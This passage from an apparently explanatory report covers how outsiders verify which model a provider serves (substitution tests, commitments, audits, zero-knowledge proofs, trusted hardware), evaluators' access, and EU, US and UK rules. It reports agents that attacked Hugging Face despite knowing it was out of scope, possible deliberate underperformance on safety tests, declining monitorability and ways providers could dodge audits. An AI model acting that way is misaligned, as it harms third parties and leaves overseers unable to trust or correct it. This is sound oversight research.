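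Only OpenAI can run these swaps, because only OpenAI has the weights. It also knows whether Astra loops its layers, and so whether a swap has to cover several loops. A published success rate with suitable controls would be far better evidence of unwritten steps than any benchmark score, provided outsiders could confirm that OpenAI had tested the same network it sells.

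## Proving which model and computation produced an answer

Even if an examiner found that replacing Tesla with Edison inside GPT-6 Astra changed its answer from boron to carbon, customers might be using a different network. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that an outside evaluator can't confirm that the model it tested is the one the company serves. The two can differ without any dishonesty. For example, the o3 that OpenAI sold in April 2025 was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested in December 2024.

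*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term model substitution for a provider secretly running a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. A provider can also cut costs without switching models. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists storing the weights with fewer bits (quantization), skipping layers, dropping earlier parts of a conversation, lowering the reasoning effort and reusing an old answer to a similar request. Some of these methods are directly relevant to process claims, because a model with less room to reason may recall an answer that it would otherwise have worked out.

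Someone other than the model's developer may be at fault. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also mentions routing services that swap models to save money, and attackers who tamper with the tokens.

### Comparing outputs with a reference

A tester who has a copy of the advertised model can compare its answers with the service's. Because models choose tokens partly at random, even identical models give different answers, so the comparison has to be statistical.

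In the rank-based uniformity test, the tester gets one answer to each prompt from the service and 100 from the local copy. The tester scores all 101, for example by the probability the local copy assigns to their words, and notes where the service's answer ranks. If the service runs the same model in the same way, its answer is equally likely to take any of the 101 places. Its ranks should then be spread evenly over many prompts, and a cluster at one end suggests a different model. Another method, model equality testing, takes several answers from both the service and the local copy and measures how closely the two groups match.

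An honest service can fail such tests if, for example, it adds its own system prompt, penalizes repeated words or chooses unlikely tokens more often. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore set thresholds that 16 to 19 honest configurations would pass. With these thresholds, neither the rank test nor model equality testing caught a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests with a substitute model. The company had adapted both tests, so the originals might do somewhat better.

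TokenRhythm's own test first finds the sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) that best fits the whole batch of answers. It then gives each answer the score

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²),

where sₜ measures how improbable the t-th token is under the advertised model, Hₜ is the average of that measure for tokens the model would produce there, and σₜ² is its variance. An answer with a z above 3 is suspicious, and the test flags the service if too many answers are. Across four main settings, it detected 10% substitution in 33% to 100% of simulated audits, and it wrongly flagged no honest service more than 6.9% of the time.

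The test did badly when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with default settings. It never detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time. An older release is an obvious choice for a provider that wants to save money unnoticed. A provider can also recognize popular benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

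The rank test and TokenRhythm's test both require the advertised model's weights, which customers of closed models don't have. Comparing answers also cannot detect a false count of hidden tokens.

Someone who holds the weights can do better by comparing activations. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends a compact fingerprint of the activations with each answer, and a checker can compare it with the activations from a fresh run. But Song points out that rerunning a request exactly requires the weights, the full text the model received and the random seed used to choose its tokens. A company might share all three with an examiner, but not with its customers.

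### What a commitment fixes

A cryptographic commitment lets a company bind itself to a particular model without revealing it. The company combines the weights with a secret random number, runs both through a hash function and publishes the short code that results. It can't later pass off other weights as the originals, because they would give a different code. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the weights. The random number prevents people from testing guesses. Without it, anyone who suspected that a product was a repackaged open model could hash the open model and compare the codes.

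The company could publish a commitment to one model and serve another, so it also needs a way to show that the committed model produced a particular answer.

### How IMMACULATE audits a provider

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that requires such evidence for only a few requests. The provider first publishes a commitment to the full-precision version of its model, which the audit uses as its reference.

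The provider then serves customers with its usual, faster software. Whenever the model chooses a token, the provider saves the scores behind the choice, or a shortened record of them. Saving this takes only about one kilobyte per token, even for the largest open models. With every answer, the provider returns the token count and a commitment to the saved scores, which fixes its record before it learns which requests are audits.

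The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's. After receiving an answer, the auditor reveals its identity and demands a proof. The provider reruns the request on the reference model, forcing it to make the same token choices so that the two texts can't drift apart. The proof has to establish that

- the reference model matches the published commitment,
- the saved scores match the commitment sent with the answer and lead to the chosen tokens,
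- the answer and the token count match those tokens, and
- the provider has correctly measured how far the saved scores are from the reference model's.

The last step measures a distance because even an honest run won't match the reference exactly. Graphics processors (GPUs) round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. One measure that Guo and colleagues use is the total variation distance,

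TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the two runs give to the i-th possible token. If one run gives "Austin" 80% and "Dallas" 20%, and the other gives them 65% and 35%, the distance is 0.15.

In honest runs of LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta, the distance was above 0.1 at 0.017% of tokens. This rose to 1.7% when the researchers stored numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, and to 11% when they substituted the much smaller LLaMA3-8B. The auditor flags an answer if too many of its tokens have large distances. Across the models and question sets, this test caught 42% to 99% of the answers from substitute models but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those from the 8-bit versions.

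Recording the scores slowed the service by at most 1%. Each audited request took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference, but a large provider would have to prove fewer than one in 100,000 requests.

Guo and colleagues present IMMACULATE as an alternative to trusted GPUs, but their prototype still relies on trusted hardware. It reruns the computation inside Intel TDX, a protected environment on the main processor, so the auditor has to trust Intel. A purely cryptographic proof could replace TDX but would require more computation.

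IMMACULATE also assumes that a provider cheats to save money, so it doesn't cover a company that uses extra computation to improve a benchmark score. The provider picks the random numbers used to choose tokens, so it could run the committed model 1,024 times, submit the best answer with that attempt's scores, and pass the audit.

### How many audits are enough

If a provider alters a share a of its requests, and an audit of an altered request detects the change with probability d, then n random audits detect at least one with probability

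P = 1 − (1 − ad)ⁿ.

If 5% of requests are altered and audits are perfectly reliable, 60 audits have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of catching at least one altered request. That chance is the same whether the service handles a million requests a day or a billion.

| Requests altered | Chance that an audit detects an altered request | Audits needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
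| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 |
| 5% | 42% (IMMACULATE's lowest rate for a substitute) | 142 |
| 5% | 1.3% (its lowest rate for an 8-bit version) | 4,608 |

Guo and colleagues assume that a cheating provider alters 10% of requests and that an audit detects 1% of the altered ones. They therefore propose running about 3,000 audits each day and tolerating up to three flagged answers, since even an honest provider might occasionally trigger one. They estimate that a provider cheating at this rate would have at least a 30% chance of exceeding the limit on any given day. Its chance of going 30 days without exceeding it would be at most 0.7³⁰, or about 0.002%.

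The risk of falsely flagging an honest provider is less certain. Guo and colleagues estimated that it happens in no more than one in 100,000 answers, but they extrapolated that rate from tests of only a few thousand.

The arithmetic also holds only if the audits are random and the provider cannot recognize them. If the provider can tell that a request comes from an auditor, it can answer that request honestly and alter its answers to the others.

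A clean result is weak evidence against rare cheating. If a provider alters one request in a thousand, 60 reliable audits will miss it 94% of the time. A customer worried about value for money may tolerate that, but someone who needs to know how a model produced one particular proof or medical recommendation needs evidence about that answer.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can provide such evidence without revealing the weights. Software turns the model's run into a long list of equations between whole numbers, covering every multiplication, rounding step and table lookup. A cheating provider might break only one equation among billions, so checking a few at random would almost certainly miss it.

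Proof systems get around this by combining the equations into polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the verifier picks a point at random from N possible values, a false polynomial passes with probability at most d/N. With a degree of one million and 2⁶⁴ possible values, that is about one in 18 trillion. Real systems combine many such checks. A zero-knowledge system also masks the values so that the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

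zkLLM (2024), an early proof system for language models, could handle models with up to 13 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured it on a model with 7 billion weights, where a proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check.

In November 2026, Anthropic and its academic partners released FlashProve. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. Pogorelec reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100, a data-centre GPU. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 to 21 seconds. The provider also needs 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Proving takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as serving the model.

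The speed of 110 tokens per second comes from proving requests in batches. *Maverick* (2026), which presents a method that needs less computation, cites a time of 58.8 seconds for FlashProve to prove the next token after a 1,024-token prompt.

According to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, FlashProve's standard proof checks only that one token was the model's most probable continuation. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly. Neither setting checks random sampling, and if a provider cuts a reply short, the proof still verifies as a valid proof of the shorter reply.

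Solberg's own system, Sable, proves the whole reply, including its end. It proved a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. A run that long would cover the coin puzzle's 2,588 hidden tokens, and 60 audits at that price would cost less than $4. The random seed depends on a number the customer supplies, so a provider can't run the model 1,024 times with different seeds and present the best answer as its only attempt.

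But Sable is not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals some values from the computation, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the weights. Solberg recommends Sable for open models and for auditors who can handle large proofs, which are 106 to 477 megabytes each.

### Proving the model that customers use

Zero-knowledge proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic, but commercial models use rounded decimals. FlashProve and Sable therefore prove an integer version of the model. In Solberg's test, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most probable next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The integer version is a good approximation, but over a long chain of thought it would soon produce different text from the original.

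A proof about the integer version applies to the answers customers get only if the company serves that version. Solberg built software to serve it. When handling 32 requests at once, the software generated text at 79% of the speed of an ordinary 8-bit version, but took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts.

Song instead leaves the serving software unchanged. The provider commits to its actual weights, hidden prompts and settings, and records the calculation as it runs. The provider then proves that randomly chosen parts are correct to within the expected rounding error. The proof covers the hidden chain of thought, so unlike CoIn's token audit, it could show that the committed model wrote the billed tokens.

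The tradeoff is a much weaker guarantee. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Lowering this limit to 10% requires 2,073 samples instead of 315, so a proof takes about 6.6 times as much work. Song also excludes the case in which a provider tries many of its own random numbers and keeps the answer it likes best.

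The system is also at an early stage. Generating a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, took 450 seconds of GPU time, and that version of the system still lacks a complete proof that it is zero-knowledge.

### Trusted hardware

A provider can avoid most of this overhead by running the model on a processor with a protected area (a trusted execution environment). When the software starts, the processor hashes what the provider has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software. If the approved software checks the hash of the weights before it runs, the signature covers the model too.

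Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of about 20% for trusted hardware on an H100, far less than the overhead of a cryptographic proof for each answer. But the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Song lists possible weaknesses, including the manufacturer's keys, its firmware, and leaks through physical side effects of the computation. These risks are greater than usual here because the company being checked often controls the machines. The method also requires particular Nvidia chips and doesn't work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

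| Method | Who must be trusted | What stays secret | Cost now |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMMACULATE prototype | Intel, and the auditor | Weights and architecture | At most 1% of speed, plus 400–900 times inference for each audited request |
| FlashProve | Nobody, if the cryptography and code are sound | Weights | About 72–94 times serving |
| Sable | Nobody, if the cryptography and code are sound | Weights, for fewer than about 19,000 proofs | 41–50 times inference |
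| GPU with trusted hardware | The chip's manufacturer | Weights and the user's text | About 20% extra |

The condition about sound code is serious. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that their protocol is secure, but Pogorelec reports that they won't promise that their paper, the Lean version and the code that runs all match. Someone has to compare them by hand. A mistake in the checking program could let false proofs through, while one in the proving program would more likely produce proofs that fail.

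Trusted hardware seems the sensible choice for routine use where the right chips are available, and a full cryptographic proof for disputed answers. IMMACULATE's random audits suit a provider that can't replace its hardware.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows that a specified computation ran, but not that the computation amounts to decomposition. A correct proof for the answer "Austin" would pass verification whether or not the network had used Texas as an intermediate step, because both computations consist of the same kinds of multiplication and addition.

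Proving that the model generated the whole chain of thought doesn't change this, because the model could still have recalled the coin puzzle's solution and written the derivation to fit it.

A proof could settle some of the disputed facts about Astra, though. The number of layers and loops is part of the computation, so OpenAI could in principle prove that Astra's opaque serial depth is below a stated limit without revealing the design. It could also prove how many reasoning tokens the model wrote. Together, these proofs would put an upper limit on how much unwritten work Astra could have done, but they wouldn't show what that work was.

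The proof also doesn't cover everything customers receive. Song's first version excludes reasoning summaries written by a separate model, and it can't establish that web search results are true. A customer could therefore have a valid proof for the answer but a misleading summary of how the model reached it.

### Joining a proof to an inspection

Inspecting a network can show whether it uses intermediate steps, and a proof can show that the company served that network. To make an examiner's findings apply to the model that customers use, the company would first publish a commitment to the weights, code and settings. An examiner with access to the weights would recompute the commitment, confirm that it matched, and then test the network with swaps such as Texas for California. The company would prove that later answers came from the committed weights, code and settings, for every request or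 in random audits.

The examiner must be able to recompute the commitment. With Sable, anyone who has the weights can do so. If a commitment included secret random numbers, the company would also have to share those numbers with the examiner.

The examiner also has to inspect the version that the company serves. If that is an integer or 8-bit version, swaps on the original are only indirect evidence, because the altered numbers might change which route the network takes. A swap can also work for one system prompt or reasoning setting and fail for another, so the commitment has to cover the system prompt and reasoning setting too.

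Even then, a success rate describes only the prompts the examiner tried. If swaps succeed on 70% of questions about capitals, a customer can't tell whether their own question was among the other 30%. To find out, an examiner could rerun the customer's request, recover the computation behind the answer and perform a swap within it. This is possible because Sable's arithmetic is exact, so the same prompt and seed always produce the same activations.

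When the company updates the weights, it has to publish a new commitment, and the examiner has to repeat the tests before the findings apply to the new model.

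## Who is allowed to look, and what the law requires

An examiner can replace a commercial model's internal representation of Texas with that of California only if the company grants access to the weights, which companies rarely do. Most outsiders can only send the model questions. The few who get more access usually have it for days or weeks, and the company can often remove material from what they publish.

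### Who gets what

Ordinary users have black-box access, and with the leading models they get at most a summary of the reasoning.

Academic researchers usually have little more access than customers. Programmes such as OpenAI's Researcher Access Program have mainly offered free API credits, which let researchers run more queries but don't let them see anything a customer can't. Academics who want to study activations therefore work on open models, which is one reason so much of the evidence about internal steps comes from Qwen, Huginn and Ouro.

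Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research may see unreleased models, raw traces and internal documents under agreements with developers. Government institutes such as the UK's AISI also test unreleased models by agreement.

Even these evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. A company can provide plenty of one of these and little of the others. An evaluator who has every trace but only two days to read them may learn less than one who has only summaries but two months to study them.

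### The argument for looking inside

Stephen Casper, a co-author of that paper, had earlier made the best-known case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), written with Carson Ezell and others. An auditor who can only send questions sees a tiny sample of what a model might do, and has no principled way to generalize from it. If a model misbehaves on one input in a million, 10,000 random questions have about a 1% chance of revealing it. An auditor who has the weights can use them to search for inputs that cause misbehaviour, and can also inspect the activations or train the model further to find abilities that don't appear in its normal behaviour.

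Casper and colleagues also argue for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results. For checking claims about reasoning, this may matter as much as access to the weights. An auditor could search the training data for the twelve-coin puzzle, or check whether graders saw the chain of thought during training.

Black-box tests can still be useful. Outsiders established with questions alone that contamination can't explain all of GPT-6 Astra's gain in unwritten reasoning. White-box access has limits too, as Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku showed, but some questions can't be answered without the weights, such as whether the network used Texas as an intermediate step to reach Austin. Casper and colleagues also recommend that auditors state what access they had. This would take companies almost no effort, and without it a reader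 can't tell whether an auditor who reports no problem looked inside the model or only asked it a few hundred questions.

### Why companies hesitate

Companies worry first about theft. Anyone who steals the weights has the model permanently, and each extra place that holds a copy of them is another target.

They also worry about copying. According to Anthropic, overseas laboratories have used distillation extensively to keep pace with American companies. Evaluators don't want raw traces for distillation, but a leaked archive of them would be just as useful to a rival.

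Casper and colleagues answer that auditors don't need to take anything away. A company could let them run white-box tests through a remote interface that doesn't release the weights, or have them work on its premises. It could also bind them to secrecy by contract, as businesses do with financial auditors. These precautions protect fairly well against theft and copying.

They work less well for trade secrets. The weights of a large model fill many disks, but one sentence can reveal that a network loops its middle layers three times. An auditor who learns this can't unlearn it, and may work with a competitor next month.

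Redwood Research has proposed a way around this for opaque serial depth. Outside evaluators would verify a report of roughly how that depth is distributed across a company's most capable models, including internal prototypes, without having to see the designs. They could interview employees, who would also have a channel for telling them if the report was false. This is weaker than the cryptographic proofs of the previous section because it relies on people telling the truth, but it is much cheaper, and a company could start next week. A company that filed a false report would also run the risk that someone who knew the design would expose it.

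### What outsiders saw of Astra

OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that Apollo Research tested a near-final version of the model for three days. For two of those days, Apollo had high-volume access to a version with a visible chain of thought. It had never had access to the chain of thought of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 as the comparison when it measured how often Astra wrote that it was being tested. Apollo thought the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way, partly because it had so little time.

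AISI also read raw reasoning. It judged how legible Astra's raw traces were, which it could not have done from summaries. The card doesn't give the number of testing days, but it notes that limited time reduced the depth of the analysis. AISI couldn't complete its tests of how easily Astra can be monitored while working as an agent.

Like ordinary customers, AISI didn't consistently get reasoning summaries through the user API. On long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% were missing. AISI had intended to use the summaries for monitoring in its cyber evaluations. An institute that can read raw traces before release may therefore have to work with less after release than the documentation describes.

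Both groups based their findings on what Astra did and wrote. Neither group's tests could have settled whether Astra loops its layers, because that would require access to either its design or its weights.

An evaluator may also test a different version from the one that customers get. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* describes a case from earlier in 2026 in which AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past GPT-5.5's safeguards on any request. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration, so the public had to rely on the company's claim. Being unable to test the final version would also undermine a finding about how a model reasons.

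Repeated access lets a government institute compare models over time. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, used AISI's pre-release tests of successive models to track the decline in monitorability, which was in some respects faster than AISI had expected. A customer who first sees each model on its release day, with at most a summary, could not have established this.

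### Six days at OpenAI

The fullest public account of an outside investigation is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It covers the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, for six days in total, after they raised questions about the data and noted that it was incomplete.

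OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and a copy of the message board that the agents had used. To read all the transcripts in six days, three people would each have to read about 72 a day, and each transcript was extremely long. The investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and used about $400,000 worth of free API credits. When there is this much evidence, investigators may have permission to read everything without any person reading all of it.

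The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators could therefore study what the model had written, but couldn't cut or alter its reasoning and rerun the model to find out which parts had affected its behaviour.

OpenAI also set limits on the subject. It defined the dates in scope, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. How the behaviour had arisen in training was not among them. The Decoder lists what METR thinks a thorough investigation needs:

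- the ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour
- complete transcripts or environments
- interviews with staff
- automated searches of the training data for similar incidents

METR would like deeper investigations to include experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes. At OpenAI, it had access to most of the relevant transcripts and to staff who answered questions. It did not have access to the main model, and the training data was outside the scope of its review.

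OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 pieces of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version for intellectual property reasons, so the investigators paraphrased others. METR says that, apart from the marked redactions, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

METR also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and it admits that this affected its judgement while it drafted the report and negotiated redactions. It stands by its conclusions, and it took no payment. But any evaluator who depends on invitations from companies will feel the same pressure, and better technical access won't remove it.

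### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much longer for its study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use.

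METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what the public gets to see when an evaluator has seen a great deal, though it did not examine how Claude reaches its answers. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

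METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is far better than undisclosed redaction, because readers at least know which conclusions they are taking on trust.

But they are taking a lot on trust. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. No other expert outside the company can check.

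The arrangement still left METR free to disagree with Anthropic. Anthropic shared a private version of its August risk report with METR for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

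Interviews can be valuable even when the public never reads them. During an earlier METR review, follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice miscommunications among its own staff. A process claim could be wrong because of a similar miscommunication, for example if the marketing team describes a method that the researchers stopped using two models ago.

Access of this kind has grown during 2026. Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey, and only summarized the results. Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with METR, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* didn't assess whether the company was right to leave it out of the report. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information,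 and more editorial independence, than outside evaluators had previously had. These arrangements were all voluntary, so a company that dislikes the result can decline the next one.

### When terms and safeguards stop a test

People without such an agreement have to follow the terms of service. OpenAI's terms have long forbidden users from trying to discover the underlying components of its models. Read strictly, that rule could cover testing whether a network loops its layers.

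OpenAI enforced its rules soon after it released o1 in September 2024. Ars Technica reported that users who tried to get the model to reveal its reasoning received emails telling them to stop or risk losing access. One recipient, Marco Figueroa, ran Mozilla's programme of rewards for finding flaws in AI systems. He complained that the policy hindered useful safety research. The companies have a legitimate interest in stopping distillers, but researchers need the trace to check whether a summary matches it.

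Safeguards can interfere with a test even when no rule forbids it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because some of their prompts were refused and others were rerouted to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

Suppose Fable would solve 80% of a test and Opus 50%, and the service sends 40% of the questions to Opus. The measured score would be

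0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%,

which describes neither model. For a test of method the damage is worse, because the tester may attribute one model's way of solving a problem to another. A company can have good reasons for sending dangerous requests to a weaker model. It should at least mark each affected answer, so that testers can leave those answers out.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers, or suspend their accounts, if they do safety research in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Independent reviewers would help decide who qualifies. A promise not to sue would do little on its own, because a company can end a study without going to court by closing the researcher's account.

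Researchers are hard to tell from distillers because both send large numbers of strange requests. The amount of hidden reasoning they need can help distinguish them. Researchers learned something about Claude's hidden reasoning from 18 traces on AIME problems, while a distiller needs enough traces to train a model. A safe harbour that let registered researchers recover a few hundred traces from their own prompts would help them a great deal but be of very little use to distillers.

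### What Europe requires

The EU has gone furthest in requiring developers to describe how their models work. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply, but Meta refused.

The code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Their developers must send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the model's architecture and training at a high level, and includes the results of risk evaluations and a random sample of the inputs and outputs from those evaluations.

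The most relevant passage concerns changes that could also affect risks from other models. Its examples include new architectures that substantially improve efficiency or capability, and information that bears on how well safeguards work, such as a chain of thought becoming less legible to humans. Both examples are close to the questions about Astra. The 2025 position paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the code turns this request into a filing to the AI Office.

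But the code doesn't prescribe a measure of monitorability. A developer could describe a decline only in prose, without a no-CoT time horizon, a maximum opaque serial depth or any other measure that the AI Office could compare between companies. The code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what that means in practice.

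The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Developers must publish a summary of the model report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. Even if OpenAI has told the AI Office how many times Astra runs its layers, OpenAI can lawfully withhold that number from everyone else.

The AI Act also lets the Commission demand access to the model itself, which no private evaluator can do. The Commission can use this power if a company's documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it suspects serious risks across the EU. Access can be through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, and it can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A European examiner could in principle run the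 swap tests that no outsider can now run on Astra, but the Commission would need people able to do it. The power exists to enforce the Act, so it wouldn't extend to settling a dispute about advertising.

### American states and the United Kingdom

| Law or practice | What the developer reports | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Architecture, training, risk evaluations and changes such as less legible reasoning | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
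| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety framework, summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk, and serious incidents | The public for the first two, with redactions; a state emergency office for incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Safety framework and serious incidents | The public for the framework; the state for incidents |
| UK practice | Whatever the developer agrees to share for testing | AISI |

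California's law requires more public disclosure than the EU's code but less information about the model. Before releasing a new model, a large developer must publish a report summarizing its assessment of catastrophic risks and stating to what extent outside evaluators took part. The developer doesn't have to describe the architecture, release any reasoning or measure monitorability. It may redact trade secrets, but it must explain what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This arrangement resembles METR's agreement with Anthropic but is legally binding.

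SB 53 also forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A claim that a model solves mathematics problems step by step would normally fall outside that rule. A claim that staff can catch dangerous plans by reading the model's chain of thought might well fall under it. General laws against deceptive advertising could cover the mathematics claim, but someone would first have to prove it false, and companies withhold the evidence needed to do that.

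The United Kingdom arguably has the most capable government testers, but they have little power. AISI is a research organization within a government department, not a regulator. The government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for the most powerful models, but it introduced no such bill in the following year. In 2026, AISI was still testing models by agreement with the companies, which is why it could find a flaw in GPT-5.5 but could not check the repair. The EU has legal powers over the companies but less of a record in testing their models.

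### Does accountability depend on readable reasoning?

Lawyers have begun to argue that hidden reasoning is a problem for the law. In *Suspicious Minds* (Lawfare, 18 November), Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) start from the year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. They contend that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that companies must not give up the ability to scrutinize their models in pursuit of greater capability.

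The Hugging Face investigation shows why this is plausible. The agents' raw reasoning revealed that they had recognized the attack as out of scope and joined in anyway. Without that reasoning, investigators would have had only a list of actions, which confused agents could also have taken. Whether the agents were confused affects what the developer has to fix, and perhaps how much blame it deserves for releasing the model.

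A defender of less readable designs could reply that the law can assign liability without examining a model's reasoning. A car manufacturer can be liable when brakes fail, though brakes don't reason at all. Courts could likewise make AI companies pay for the harm their models cause, regardless of the models' reasoning, and let each company choose the safest design. A duty to keep reasoning readable might rule out cheaper and better models, and might produce readable traces that explain little.

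This reply is a strong argument against banning particular architectures but a weaker one against requiring disclosure, because liability works only when someone notices the harm and can trace it to a cause. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that if a model deliberately did badly on a safety test, it would be hard to tell from its actions alone whether it had failed on purpose or lacked the ability. Nobody would sue over a result that looked like an honest failure. Compensation also doesn't help a hospital that wants to know, before it relies on a diagnosis, whether the model worked through the patient's symptoms or recalled a similar case. The hospital needs evidence about the method, which neither European nor Californian law requires the developer to supply.
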